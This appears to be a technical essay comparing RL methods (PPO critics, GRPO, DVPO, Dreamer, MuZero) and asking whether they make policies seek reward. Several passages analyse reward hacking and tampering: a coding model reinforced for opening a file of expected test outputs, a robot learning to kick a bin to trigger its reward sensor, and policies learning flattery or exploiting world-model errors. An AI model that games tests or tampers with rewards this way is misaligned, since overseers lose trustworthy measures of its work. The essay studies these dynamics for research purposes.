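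PPG needed less experience than PPO in nearly all 16 video games in the Procgen benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues attribute more of this benefit to the features that the policy gained than to the more accurate critic. Their results imply that learning to predict return can give a policy features that help it act. The policy keeps those features after training, so PPG is a clear case of value prediction shaping a deployed policy. The results don't establish that the policy predicts its return when it chooses an action, or that it would pursue reward at the expense of the task.

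Results for plain PPO conflict on whether the policy and value function should share layers. Cobbe and colleagues found that sharing was critical in Procgen, whereas Garcin and colleagues found that separate networks did better there, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. Differences between the implementations could explain the conflict.

Garcin and colleagues also found that, in PPO on Procgen, the separate critic's features held 41% more information about the return than a shared network's features. The separate policy's features held 37% more than the shared network's, which is surprising because the policy network received no gradient from the value loss.

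One possible explanation was that the advantages taught the policy to extract the same information as the critic. Another was that they steered the policy into situations where the game's images themselves contained more information about the return. To distinguish these, the researchers calculated what fraction of the available information the policy's features captured. This fraction did not change significantly when they separated the networks, which favours the second explanation. The critic had changed the data that the policy learned from, and there was no sign that its knowledge had passed directly into the policy. This effect on data collection usually lowered the agent's scores.

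These agents were small networks that learned video games from scratch. A language model has already learned a great deal about rewards and grading before PPO begins, so a small update from the advantages might draw on knowledge that a game-playing network lacks. No experiment in the paper tests this. The result carries over in one respect, because NVIDIA's library, like InstructGPT, uses a separate critic, so the advantages are the only connection between the policy and the critic.

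### Training with no critic, a small critic or a frozen one

Several newer methods remove the critic or change it drastically to save computing power or improve results. They also give some idea of what a critic contributes.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped objective but eliminates the value model (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others get about −0.58.

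The group's mean is close to the baseline in the proof, but it includes the reward of the answer being evaluated. Without the division by the standard deviation, including that reward multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/n for a group of n answers and leaves its direction unchanged.

GRPO has no value network, but the group's mean reward estimates how well the current policy does on the prompt, which is what a critic would estimate at the first token. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity. GRPO has no estimate partway through an answer, so every token in an answer receives the same advantage. When a solution fails, its good steps therefore become less probable along with the mistake that caused the failure.

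Whether PPO is still the dominant method in 2026 depends partly on what counts as PPO. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) calls PPO and its variants the most widely used algorithms for language models, but it counts GRPO as a variant. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says that methods without a critic have become the mainstream for training models to reason, and cites GRPO and its descendants, including the one behind Alibaba's Qwen models. *CATPO* (2026) notes that GRPO was also the basis for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face now keeps its PPO trainer in the experimental part of its library, while NVIDIA continues to develop PPO and describes it as widely used for alignment. None of these sources establishes what the leading closed labs use.

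New research on critics in 2026 includes *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) and *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). *To Critic Or Not To Critic* is the largest comparison among these works, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and it found that neither PPO nor GRPO was better overall. PPO generally led when batches were small. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed versions of PPO that relied heavily on bootstrapping and matched those that relied on it lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. GRPO's improvement relative to PPO with larger batches fits the mathematics above, because averaging over more samples reduces noise but doesn't remove the bias from an inaccurate critic.

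AsyPPO, developed by Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, keeps the critic but makes it much smaller than the policy. In their first experiment, a single 0.6-billion-parameter critic improved an 8-billion-parameter policy's performance on maths problems, though less than a full-sized critic did. Adding a second small critic barely helped at first because the two critics' estimates were nearly identical. Both had started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data. The researchers then divided the answers to each prompt between the two critics, which made their estimates differ and their average more useful.

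The complete method beat standard PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with policies of 8 and 14 billion. Part of the gain came from also ignoring the advantages at tokens where AsyPPO's two critics agree most closely, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn from them. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the critics' size, but it shows that a critic can be useful without being as capable as the policy, as the much larger gap between critic and policy in InstructGPT already suggested.

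*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach to GRPO and has a value model provide the entire training signal. Its method, DVPO, trains a value model on the data normally used to train a reward model, then freezes it. The policy learns from the frozen model's estimate for each token, with no new reward scores. DVPO matched or exceeded the other methods tested on three benchmarks of answer quality, while using 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time.

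The DVPO paper argues that a critic trained on a fixed reward model adds no new information, because everything it learns comes ultimately from the original human judgments. This is right about the source of the information, but a value estimate also depends on the policy, which changes during training. DVPO accounts for this by giving the value model samples of the policy's behaviour. However, its formal proof assumes that the frozen value model's estimates stay close to the current policy's true values, which has to be tested empirically.

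DVPO also loses a safeguard, because actual rewards can't correct a frozen value model. In the basket example, rewards of 0 would eventually correct a critic that expected 12. If DVPO's value model assigns too high a value to flattery, the policy will learn to flatter for as long as training continues.

### What the comparisons imply about goals

One hypothesis is that a policy trained with PPO comes to pursue reward by absorbing its critic's predictions. GRPO has no learned critic, so if this were the only way, a policy trained only with GRPO should not become a reward-seeker. Finding reward-seeking in such a policy would therefore show that a value head is not necessary for it. GRPO has already produced highly capable policies without a value head.

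A critic could still affect which habits a policy forms, by assigning credit more precisely. For example, a programming model might find a file containing the expected test outputs. The critic estimates a 30% chance of passing the tests before the model opens the file and a 90% chance afterwards. With γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the temporal-difference error for opening the file is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so PPO strongly reinforces that step. GRPO would spread the credit evenly over the whole successful answer, including its irrelevant parts. Both methods reinforce the exploit, though PPO might establish it faster or as a narrower habit. Neither update requires the policy to have any belief about reward.

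The experiments measured performance and efficiency, but not the policies' goals. Wei and colleagues compared how efficiently the methods learned, the AsyPPO experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, and Huang and colleagues assessed answer quality.

To test the critic's effect on goals directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same prompts and rewards, using GRPO, PPO with a separate critic, and PPO with a critic that shares layers with the policy. Once the copies reached similar scores, the researchers could give each one the contrasting beliefs about graders and users that Højmark and colleagues devised, and compare the resulting gaps in behavior. They would need several runs of each method, because a baseline can change the final policy even when it doesn't change the expected gradient.

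## How Dreamer trains a policy in imagined rollouts

PPO's policy learns from the actions it took and the rewards it received, along with the critic's forecasts. In Dreamer, the world model generates the rollouts that the policy learns from, predicting both the states and the rewards. Dreamer therefore relies much more on reward estimates during training than PPO does, although neither policy uses them when choosing actions.

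### Collecting, modelling and imagining

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version of Dreamer. Dreamer repeatedly fits the world model to recorded experience, trains the actor and critic on imagined rollouts that start from recorded states, and runs the actor in the environment to collect more experience.

The agent begins with five episodes of random actions. It then repeatedly trains its networks for 100 steps and runs the actor for one episode, adding noise to its actions so that it explores. Each training step draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 time steps and updates the world model on them. It then starts a 15-step imagined rollout from each of those 2,500 recorded states, which gives the actor and critic 37,500 imagined steps to learn from. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*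 that DreamerV2 learned each Atari game from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs it received.

Suppose the office robot once drove past a can without picking it up. Starting from that recorded moment, Dreamer can imagine the robot closing its gripper on the can and driving to the bin, and reinforce that sequence of actions even though the robot has never carried it out. If the world model has learned that impacts set off the sensor, the same mechanism could teach the robot to kick the bin before it has ever kicked one, which matters for arguments about reward tampering.

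The cycle also works outside simulations. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a system called DayDreamer ran it on physical robots and kept updating the world model and the actor as new experience came in.

### What the world model learns

The first Dreamer's world model has three parts:

- Representation model: p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)
- Transition model: q(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
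- Reward model: q(rₜ | sₜ)

Here oₜ is the observation, such as a camera image, aₜ₋₁ is the previous action, and sₜ is the latent state, a short list of numbers that summarises the agent's situation. The representation model computes the latent state with the help of the current image. The transition model has to predict the same state without seeing the image, and the reward model predicts the reward from the state. (This "reward model" is the world model's reward predictor, not the kind used in RLHF.)

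During training, another network reconstructs the image from the latent state, so that the state keeps the relevant details. The loss also pulls the transition model's prediction and the representation model's output towards each other. Once the transition model is accurate, Dreamer can imagine rollouts as sequences of latent states and predict rewards from them without producing any images.

Dreamer keeps the world model fixed while it trains the actor. Otherwise, the easiest way to raise the predicted reward might be to change the model's predictions instead of improving the actor. Another survey with the same title, *Physical AI* (2026), notes that updating a world model to maximise its own predicted reward would not necessarily make it more accurate about the physical world.

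### Scoring an imagined rollout

A 15-step rollout often ends before the important reward arrives, so Dreamer uses the critic to estimate the rest. It combines predicted rewards and value estimates in the λ-return, which it computes backwards from the end of the rollout:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

At the final state, R is the critic's estimate v. λ has the same role as in PPO's generalised advantage estimation, and subtracting v(sₜ) from the λ-return gives the same advantage estimate that PPO uses. Every version of Dreamer described here with a published value of λ uses 0.95.

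Suppose the robot imagines picking up a can and driving to the bin, but the rollout ends before it opens the gripper. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the calculation starts from the bottom row:

| Imagined action | Predicted reward | Critic's value for the next state | λ-return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gripper | −1 | 4 | −1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 5.34) = 3.75 |
| Drive towards the bin | −1 | 6 | −1 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 7.1) = 5.34 |
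| Drive up to the bin | −1 | 9 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |

The three predicted rewards have a discounted sum of −2.71, the same as the robot would get by driving in circles. This rollout looks worthwhile because of the critic's estimate of 9 at the end. The critic learns from the same numbers. If it had valued the starting state at 3, training would move that estimate towards 3.75.

Hafner and colleagues also trained a version with no critic, in which the actor maximised only the rewards within the rollout. It did well on reactive tasks such as walking, but was short-sighted on tasks where the reward for an action comes much later.

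### Gradients through the predictions

The first Dreamer trains its actor by calculating how the predicted return would change if the actor changed its actions slightly. Take a robot on a straight track that chooses a distance a to drive from position x. The learned dynamics are x′ = x + a, and the reward model predicts a reward of 10 − (x′ − 2)², which is highest at the bin, 2 metres along the track. From x = 0, the actor drives 0.5 metres, for a predicted reward of 7.75. The chain rule gives

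dr/da = dr/dx′ × dx′/da = −2(0.5 − 2) × 1 = 3

The positive result means that driving further would raise the predicted reward, so the update makes the actor drive further. In the full algorithm, the chain runs through every step of the rollout, including the transition model, the predicted rewards and the critic's values. Because actions are sampled, Dreamer draws the random noise separately and computes each action as a deterministic function of that noise and the actor's output, which lets the gradient pass through.

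PPO would learn differently from the same drive. If the robot received a real reward of 7.75, PPO would make that distance more probable if the critic had predicted 7, and less probable if it had predicted 8. Neither update would indicate that driving further is better, so PPO would have to discover that by sampling other distances. PPO's critic only helps to compute the advantage, and no gradient passes through its prediction into the action. In the first Dreamer, the actor learns to raise the predicted rewards and values themselves.

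The two methods therefore respond differently to errors. Suppose the reward model wrongly places the highest reward at 3 metres, just past the bin. Dreamer's gradient pushes the actor towards 3 metres, and more imagined rollouts would reinforce the mistake. Retraining the reward model corrects it after the robot drives there and records a low reward. PPO has no reward model in this example, so it learns from the real rewards, which would favour stopping at 2 metres.

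The first Dreamer's training algorithm uses the chain rule to calculate how the actor's actions affect reward, then changes the actor's weights accordingly. Although the actor learns from this information, the finished actor could be only a rule for driving to the 2-metre mark, without any representation of the reward curve that produced it.

### From DreamerV2 to Dreamer 4

Later versions moved away from sending gradients through the world model. DreamerV2 combined that method with the policy-gradient update that PPO builds on, which researchers call Reinforce. At each imagined step, its actor minimises

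−ρ log π(aₜ | sₜ)(Rₜ − v(sₜ)) − (1 − ρ)Rₜ − η × entropy

The first term is Reinforce, which treats the advantage as a fixed number. The second raises the λ-return directly, using gradients through the learned dynamics. The third, weighted by η, encourages varied actions. Hafner and colleagues used only Reinforce for Atari games (ρ = 1) and only gradients through the dynamics for continuous control (ρ = 0), because each worked substantially better in its own domain.

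Atari actions are discrete, so gradients can't pass through them directly. DreamerV2 can still compute gradients through the dynamics by treating each action as if it were continuous, which reduces noise but introduces bias. An earlier version combined these gradients with Reinforce. Removing Reinforce lowered the score on 44 of 55 games, while removing the gradients through the dynamics lowered it on 24 and raised it on 18.

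DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for both discrete and continuous actions. It divides large advantages by the typical range of returns so that one setting can work across tasks with very different rewards. Its actor update is therefore close to PPO's without the clipping. Gradients flow from the reward predictor into the actor in the first Dreamer and in DreamerV2's continuous-control agents, but not in DreamerV3. An argument that these gradients make the policy a reward-seeker would apply only to those earlier agents.

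The remaining difference is that DreamerV3 computes the return from imagined rewards, but PPO can also train inside a world model. For example, the SimPLe agent trains a PPO policy on the predictions of a learned video model.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded video of people playing, without playing the game during training. It first learned to predict the videos. It then gained a policy head, which imitated the players, and a reward head, which predicted whether they had completed tasks such as obtaining an item. Finally, reinforcement learning improved the policy in imagined rollouts while the main network stayed frozen.

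In that final phase, Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of each advantage, so an imagined action with an advantage of 0.75 is reinforced as strongly as one with an advantage of 75. A single reward prediction that is far too high therefore can't dominate an update through its size, but it can still move the policy in the wrong direction. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to the version that imitated human players.

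| Version | Main signal for the actor | Gradient through the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | The λ-return | Yes |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Advantage for Atari; λ-return for continuous control | Only for continuous control |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Advantage, scaled by the range of returns | No |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | Sign of the advantage, with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | No |

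In 1,000 hour-long Minecraft episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings. An imitation policy built on Google's Gemma 3 model made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues also found that the policy reached milestones faster with imagination training than with imitation alone.

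DreamerV3 found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, but under different conditions. It learned by playing the game for 100 million steps and had simplified crafting commands. Dreamer 4 had to use a mouse and keyboard, although it received a sequence of prompts leading it through the intermediate tasks.

### One action at deployment

Suppose a trained DreamerV3 robot is at the bin with a can in its gripper. The sequence model first uses the previous state and action to update the recurrent state, which carries the robot's memory. The encoder combines this memory with the new camera image to produce the rest of the latent state. The actor, a three-layer network, takes both parts as input and outputs a probability for each action. The robot samples an action from these probabilities and opens its gripper.

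In this process, the world model only summarises the present and the past. It does not predict what would happen if the robot opened its gripper or drove on, and neither the reward predictor nor the critic scores those options.

### Reward information in the actor's input

The latent state that the actor reads is not neutral with respect to reward. DreamerV3 trains its encoder and sequence model partly by minimising

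−ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

where hₜ is the recurrent state, zₜ is the part that includes the new observation, xₜ is the input to reconstruct, rₜ is the reward, and cₜ records whether the episode continues. The second term pushes the latent state to contain whatever helps to predict reward. The reward predictor has only one layer, so the information must be fairly easy to extract, and the actor's three layers could in principle compute something similar.

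However, Dreamer's performance barely depends on this pressure. When Hafner and colleagues stopped DreamerV2's reward predictions from shaping the latent state, its average Atari score fell from 0.25 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is the human world record. The score improved on 15 games, got worse on 22 and stayed about the same on 18. When they instead stopped image reconstruction from shaping the state, the average fell to 0.01. Hafner and colleagues also found that DreamerV3 relies mostly on reconstruction.

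The state still contained reward information in this experiment. The reward predictor still predicted rewards from a state shaped by images, and the actor still learned from those predictions. In many games, the images alone are enough to predict when a reward is due. DreamerV3's Minecraft agent also had a more direct source, an input listing the largest number of each item it had held so far. The agent earned a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items, so this list implied which rewards it had already collected.

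DreamerV3's reward predictor estimates the reward for the current state, such as one in which a can has just landed in the bin. To compare actions by their future reward, the actor would also have to predict where each action leads. Dreamer 4's policy has some information about future rewards because its policy head and reward head use the same internal summary, which was trained to predict rewards up to eight steps ahead. Those rewards come from recordings of human players, so they reflect what the players did next rather than what each possible action would earn.

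Even if the actor's input contains information about reward, the actor may not use it as reward. For example, a can in the gripper above an open bin predicts a high reward, but a robot that aims only to put trash away also needs to recognise that situation. A researcher who could decode the expected reward from the robot's latent state would still not know whether the robot aimed to get reward or only to put trash away.

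### Dreamer compared with PlaNet

The closest comparison between Dreamer and a decision-time planner is with PlaNet, an earlier agent from Hafner's group. PlaNet, described in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018), learns a world model but has no policy or value network. Before acting, it searches for the action sequence with the highest total predicted reward.

Hafner and colleagues gave Dreamer and PlaNet the same kind of world model and tested both on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. The agents saw only images, and the maximum score was 1,000. They also compared both agents with published scores for D4PG, a strong algorithm that learns a policy without a world model.

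| Agent | How it chooses actions | Environment steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Trained actor | 5 million | 823 |
| PlaNet | Planning before each action | 5 million | 332 |
| D4PG | Trained actor | 100 million | 786 |

Dreamer's lead over D4PG in score is slightly smaller than their averages suggest, because D4PG's average covers only 18 of the 20 tasks. On those 18, Dreamer averages about 814 with a twentieth of D4PG's experience. PlaNet may have been at a disadvantage, since every agent in this test repeated each action twice, whereas PlaNet's original experiments used a number of repeats chosen for each task. Dreamer took about 3 hours of computation per million steps and PlaNet took 11.

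Judging by the scores on individual tasks, much of the gap between Dreamer and PlaNet seems to come from the critic. On a walking task with frequent rewards, PlaNet scored 945 and Dreamer 962. On a task that required swinging up a pole and gave a reward only near the end of the movement, PlaNet scored 0.64 and Dreamer 812. PlaNet counts only the rewards within its planning horizon, so when there are none, it has no basis for choosing one action sequence over another. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a trained policy is better than planning in general, because a planner with a critic could account for later rewards.

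### Exploiting errors in the world model

A policy trained on predicted rewards can learn to exploit mistakes in the predictions. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported a well-known case in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). They trained a small controller inside a learned simulation of the video game Doom, in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs. In some rollouts, the controller moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. Their earlier account, *World Models*, also shows the controller making fireballs disappear after the monsters had fired them.

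The problem was worst when the simulation's predictions were nearly deterministic. The model then got stuck in a pattern where no fireballs formed, and a policy could get the perfect score of 2,100 most of the time. Such a policy did worse than random actions in the real game. Making the simulation more random made the flaws harder to exploit.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that the controller learned through an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and keeps the best. The problem arose even though no gradient passed through the world model, so DreamerV3's switch to Reinforce doesn't remove the risk. Sending gradients through the model may increase the risk, though, and the survey *World Models* describes methods that do this as more vulnerable to model errors.

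A policy that exploits its world model is not necessarily seeking reward, and neither is a robot that acts on a faulty critic. The Doom controller, for example, exploited its model in ways that got very little reward in the real game.

In a more recent example, *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes training inside a world model to make a Unitree G1 humanoid robot pick up a box. In one rollout, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the imagined box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and an invisible force pulled the box towards it. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and retrained the world model on the recordings, after which the exploits stopped working.

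In Dreamer's ordinary training cycle, the actor keeps trying its current behaviour in the real environment, and the world model learns from the results. World-VLA-Loop, a robot-training method described in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), also feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into its world model. A fixed world model fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after it changes.

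Dreamer starts each rollout from a recorded state and usually stops after about 15 steps, so errors have less time to build up. Its critic can still carry errors past the end of the rollout because it learns from imagined returns. DreamerV3 partly counters this by also training the critic on rewards from recorded experience, with a weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for imagined rollouts.

Agents that learn only from recordings can't test an exploit, so they need other protections. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) summarises methods that keep the policy away from situations where the world model is uncertain, or that subtract a penalty from the predicted reward there. Dreamer 4 relies on its penalty for departing from human play and on how it trains the world model. Half of its later training data consists of sequences in which players complete a task, and a model that learned to predict the game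 from those would predict success too often. So Dreamer 4 trains its video predictions only on the other half, which it samples uniformly from all the recordings. It also withholds the current task from the world model, so that an instruction to find diamonds can't directly make diamonds appear in the predictions.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) adds an estimate of how reliable the agent's imagined rollouts are. When researchers changed two rooms of a maze in one test, the new method raised an alarm in both, while the original DreamerV3 raised none. When the agent also used this estimate to choose actions, it reached a goal at step 190, compared with step 362 for DreamerV3.

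Sometimes the world model is too inaccurate to optimise a policy inside it. *Dream to Remember* (2026) adapts robot policies in imagination by rewarding them whenever a frozen classifier judges the task complete. The researchers did not train such a classifier for one of the world models they tried, because they judged that model too inaccurate. *Dream-MPC*, by contrast, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that involves swinging up a two-part pendulum.

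These remedies are all meant to bring the predicted rewards closer to the real reward signal, or to keep the policy where the predictions are reliable. They do not correct a flawed reward signal. If kicking the bin really sets off the sensor, a more accurate world model will make the robot more likely to learn to kick it.

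## Agents that consult reward estimates before each action

Some agents estimate how much reward each option would bring before choosing one. The simplest need only one network, while MuZero uses a world model, a critic and a policy together in a search. A trained Dreamer robot, by contrast, opens its gripper at the bin because its actor gives that action a high probability.

### Q-values and model-predictive control

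A critic's value V(s) estimates the return from a state. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as the agent can from then on. Suppose the office robot is at the bin with a can, and its network outputs a Q-value of 4.5 for opening the gripper and 2 for driving on. It opens the gripper because 4.5 is higher. Such an agent needs no separate policy network, since "take the action with the highest Q-value" is already a policy. An algorithm called Q-learning trains the estimates towards

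r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward received plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state.

PPO's critic can't rank actions this way because its only input is a state. To compare two actions with it, an agent has to know which state each action leads to. This is easy for a language model, since adding a token to the response gives the next state exactly. A robot needs a simulator or a world model to predict the next state.

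Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model to compare whole sequences of actions, starting from the agent's current situation. A typical score for a sequence of n actions is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where the rewards and the final state sₙ are the model's predictions. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes what happened and plans again. If the can slips out of the gripper, the next plan starts with the can on the floor. PlaNet works like this but leaves out the final value term, which is why it did badly when rewards came late. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe planners of this kind as robust to uncertainty and quick to adapt, but possibly inadequate for strategic games such as Go.

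### A small search in MuZero

MuZero doesn't score a fixed set of sequences. It builds a tree of possible futures one step at a time, and uses what it has found so far to decide where to look next. Each pass through the tree is called a simulation. At every state on the way down, the search picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q is the average return found so far for that action, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it from that state, and the total covers all actions from that state. (The full formula has one more term, which is negligible in a small search.) The search therefore tries the policy's favoured actions early, and their bonus shrinks with repeated visits.

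Suppose the robot has a can in its gripper and can drive to the bin or to the laundry basket. Each drive has a predicted reward of −0.1, a can in the bin earns a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. These numbers keep values roughly between 0 and 1. (MuZero rescales values to this range automatically.) The policy network assigns a probability of 0.6 to the basket and 0.4 to the bin. The critic also rates the basket higher, with a value of 0.8 for the state there and 0.7 for the state at the bin. But the world model correctly predicts that opening the gripper earns 1 at the bin and nothing at the basket.

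| Simulation | Imagined actions | Return | Average for the first action | Visits to bin and basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basket | −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62 | Basket: 0.62 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | Basket, open gripper | −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.1 | Basket: 0.26 | 0 and 2 |
| 3 | Bin | −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.53 | Bin: 0.53 | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Bin, open gripper | −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 | Bin: 0.67 | 2 and 2 |
| 5 | As in 4, continuing past the end | 0.8 | Bin: 0.71 | 3 and 2 |
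| 6 | As in 5 | 0.8 | Bin: 0.73 | 4 and 2 |

The first simulation goes to the basket because all scores start at zero and, in this example, the more probable action wins ties. It stops at a state that is new to the search, so the critic's value is used in place of the rewards that would follow. The second simulation goes one step further and finds no reward. Before the third, the bin's score is 0 + 1.25 × 0.4 × √2 = 0.71, and the basket's is 0.26 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.61, so the search switches to the bin.

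MuZero then chooses its real action according to the visits, not the averages. With visits of 4 and 2, it drives to the bin with a probability of two thirds. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the most visited action more likely. At 0.25, which Schrittwieser and colleagues used late in training on Atari games, the probability is 4⁴ / (4⁴ + 2⁴), or about 94%. An agent that looked only one step ahead would have compared 0.62 with 0.53 and gone to the basket.

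MuZero also trains its policy network to match the share of search visits each action received, so the network's probability for the bin would move from 40% towards 67%. The robot might later choose the bin without any search.

### What search adds to MuZero

MuZero uses search to produce training targets for its policy network, to choose actions while collecting experience, and to choose actions when the trained agent is tested. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on separately to measure how much each contributes. They trained agents on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Pac-Man with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and control of three simulated bodies (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). They scaled scores so that 0% is an untrained network's score and 100% is the full MuZero's.

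| Learning targets | Search when collecting data | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of lookahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Full search | No | No | 68.5% |
| One step of lookahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Full search | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full search | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. When the researchers removed search only at test time, the agent kept between 88% and 100% of its full score on six of the eight tasks. Its score fell to 32.6% of the full score on Acrobot and 55.5% on Go, where its win rate against a strong amateur-level program dropped from 72% to 40%.

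The medians don't show how much results varied between tasks. The agent scored about zero on Acrobot when it used search only to compute learning targets, and about zero on Sokoban when it used search only to collect data. On Hero and the simplified Pac-Man, the agent that used search only to collect data scored higher than the full MuZero.

More search at test time didn't help much either. Raising the number of simulations to 625 left the median score 4.7 percentage points below the normal agent's, possibly because errors in the learned model build up. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the model, the median gain was only about 2 points. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar contrast between games. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to 100 times as much search time as in training, but in Atari the gains were slight and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still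 played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the policy network alone.

An engineer could therefore turn a trained MuZero agent into something like a deployed Dreamer agent by switching off its search. In many tasks, performance would drop only slightly, because the policy has already learned much of what the search finds.

Agents that are still learning may depend more on search. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that planning substantially improved on the policy network throughout training in the three games tested, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Breakout.

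### Decision-time and background planning compared

Alver and Precup first compared decision-time and background planning in classical agents that store their values in tables. The decision-time planner starts from a fixed policy, simulates many rollouts from the current state and takes the most promising action. The background planner, a version of Dyna-Q, keeps planning with its model until the values stop changing.

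In a simple grid world, the researchers gave both planners a series of ten models that started with the goal in the wrong place and moved it step by step to the right one. The decision-time planner did better than the background planner with the misleading models and worse with the accurate ones, because background planning made fuller use of the model. When the agents learned their own models from experience, the background planner overtook the decision-time planner as the models became accurate.

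With neural networks, the advantage shifted to decision-time planning. The modern decision-time planner in these tests searches ahead and relies on a value network trained only on real experience. The background planner also trains its value network on simulated experience, which slowed it down in small navigation tasks. When it used only simulated experience, it sometimes never came close to the best possible score. The decision-time planner performed only slightly worse when it had to look 15 steps ahead instead of one. It also did significantly better than the background planner on test tasks that neither had trained on, because it could improve on its learned policy by planning at decision time.

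These experiments don't show that MuZero is better than Dreamer, because the background planner in them simulated only one step at a time and chose actions by comparing values. This made it closer to Dyna-Q than to Dreamer, which has a separate actor. Dreamer also beat PlaNet, a decision-time planner, by a wide margin.

Hamrick and colleagues were also less optimistic about search on new tasks. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the simplified Pac-Man and tested them on other mazes. Search with the learned model gave very slight gains up to 125 simulations, after which scores fell sharply. A perfect simulator helped more, but scores still levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new mazes. Their explanation is that search also needs a policy and a value function that work in the new setting.

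### Using a critic to judge unfamiliar actions

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, and any amount of it made performance collapse. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper, ignores the policy's probabilities and takes the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed even with a perfect simulator, when the value function was the only learned part that the search relied on. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest value. An agent that did this played much worse than one that only followed its policy network.

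The researchers attribute the collapse to a mismatch between the policy and the value function. The value function was trained on states the agent reached, so its errors are likely to be larger for actions the policy rarely takes. Choosing the action with the highest estimate then favours actions whose values are most overestimated.

This can happen even if the errors cancel out on average. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 0.9 and the critic estimates it correctly. Four rarely used actions are worth 0.3 each, and the critic's estimate of each is independently 0.7 too high or 0.7 too low, with equal probability. The chance that at least one of them gets a higher estimate than the usual action is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. MuZero's normal search is less exposed to this because it chooses actions by visit count, and an action with a low policy probability gets few visits unless its early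 results are good.

World models have the same weakness. In a study of MuZero, He and colleagues removed the critic from the search and estimated returns with random rollouts in the learned model. The model's predictions were less accurate for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. When the search gave every action an equal prior probability, it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Using the policy's probabilities instead kept the search among actions for which the model was more accurate, but model errors still limited how far planning could improve on the policy.

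A critic that is good enough for PPO training may still be unreliable for choosing actions. During training, it only has to evaluate states that the policy reached, and an error that applies equally to every action in a state doesn't bias the expected first update. When the critic is used to choose actions, it has to estimate the differences in value between possible next states correctly, including states that the policy would normally avoid.

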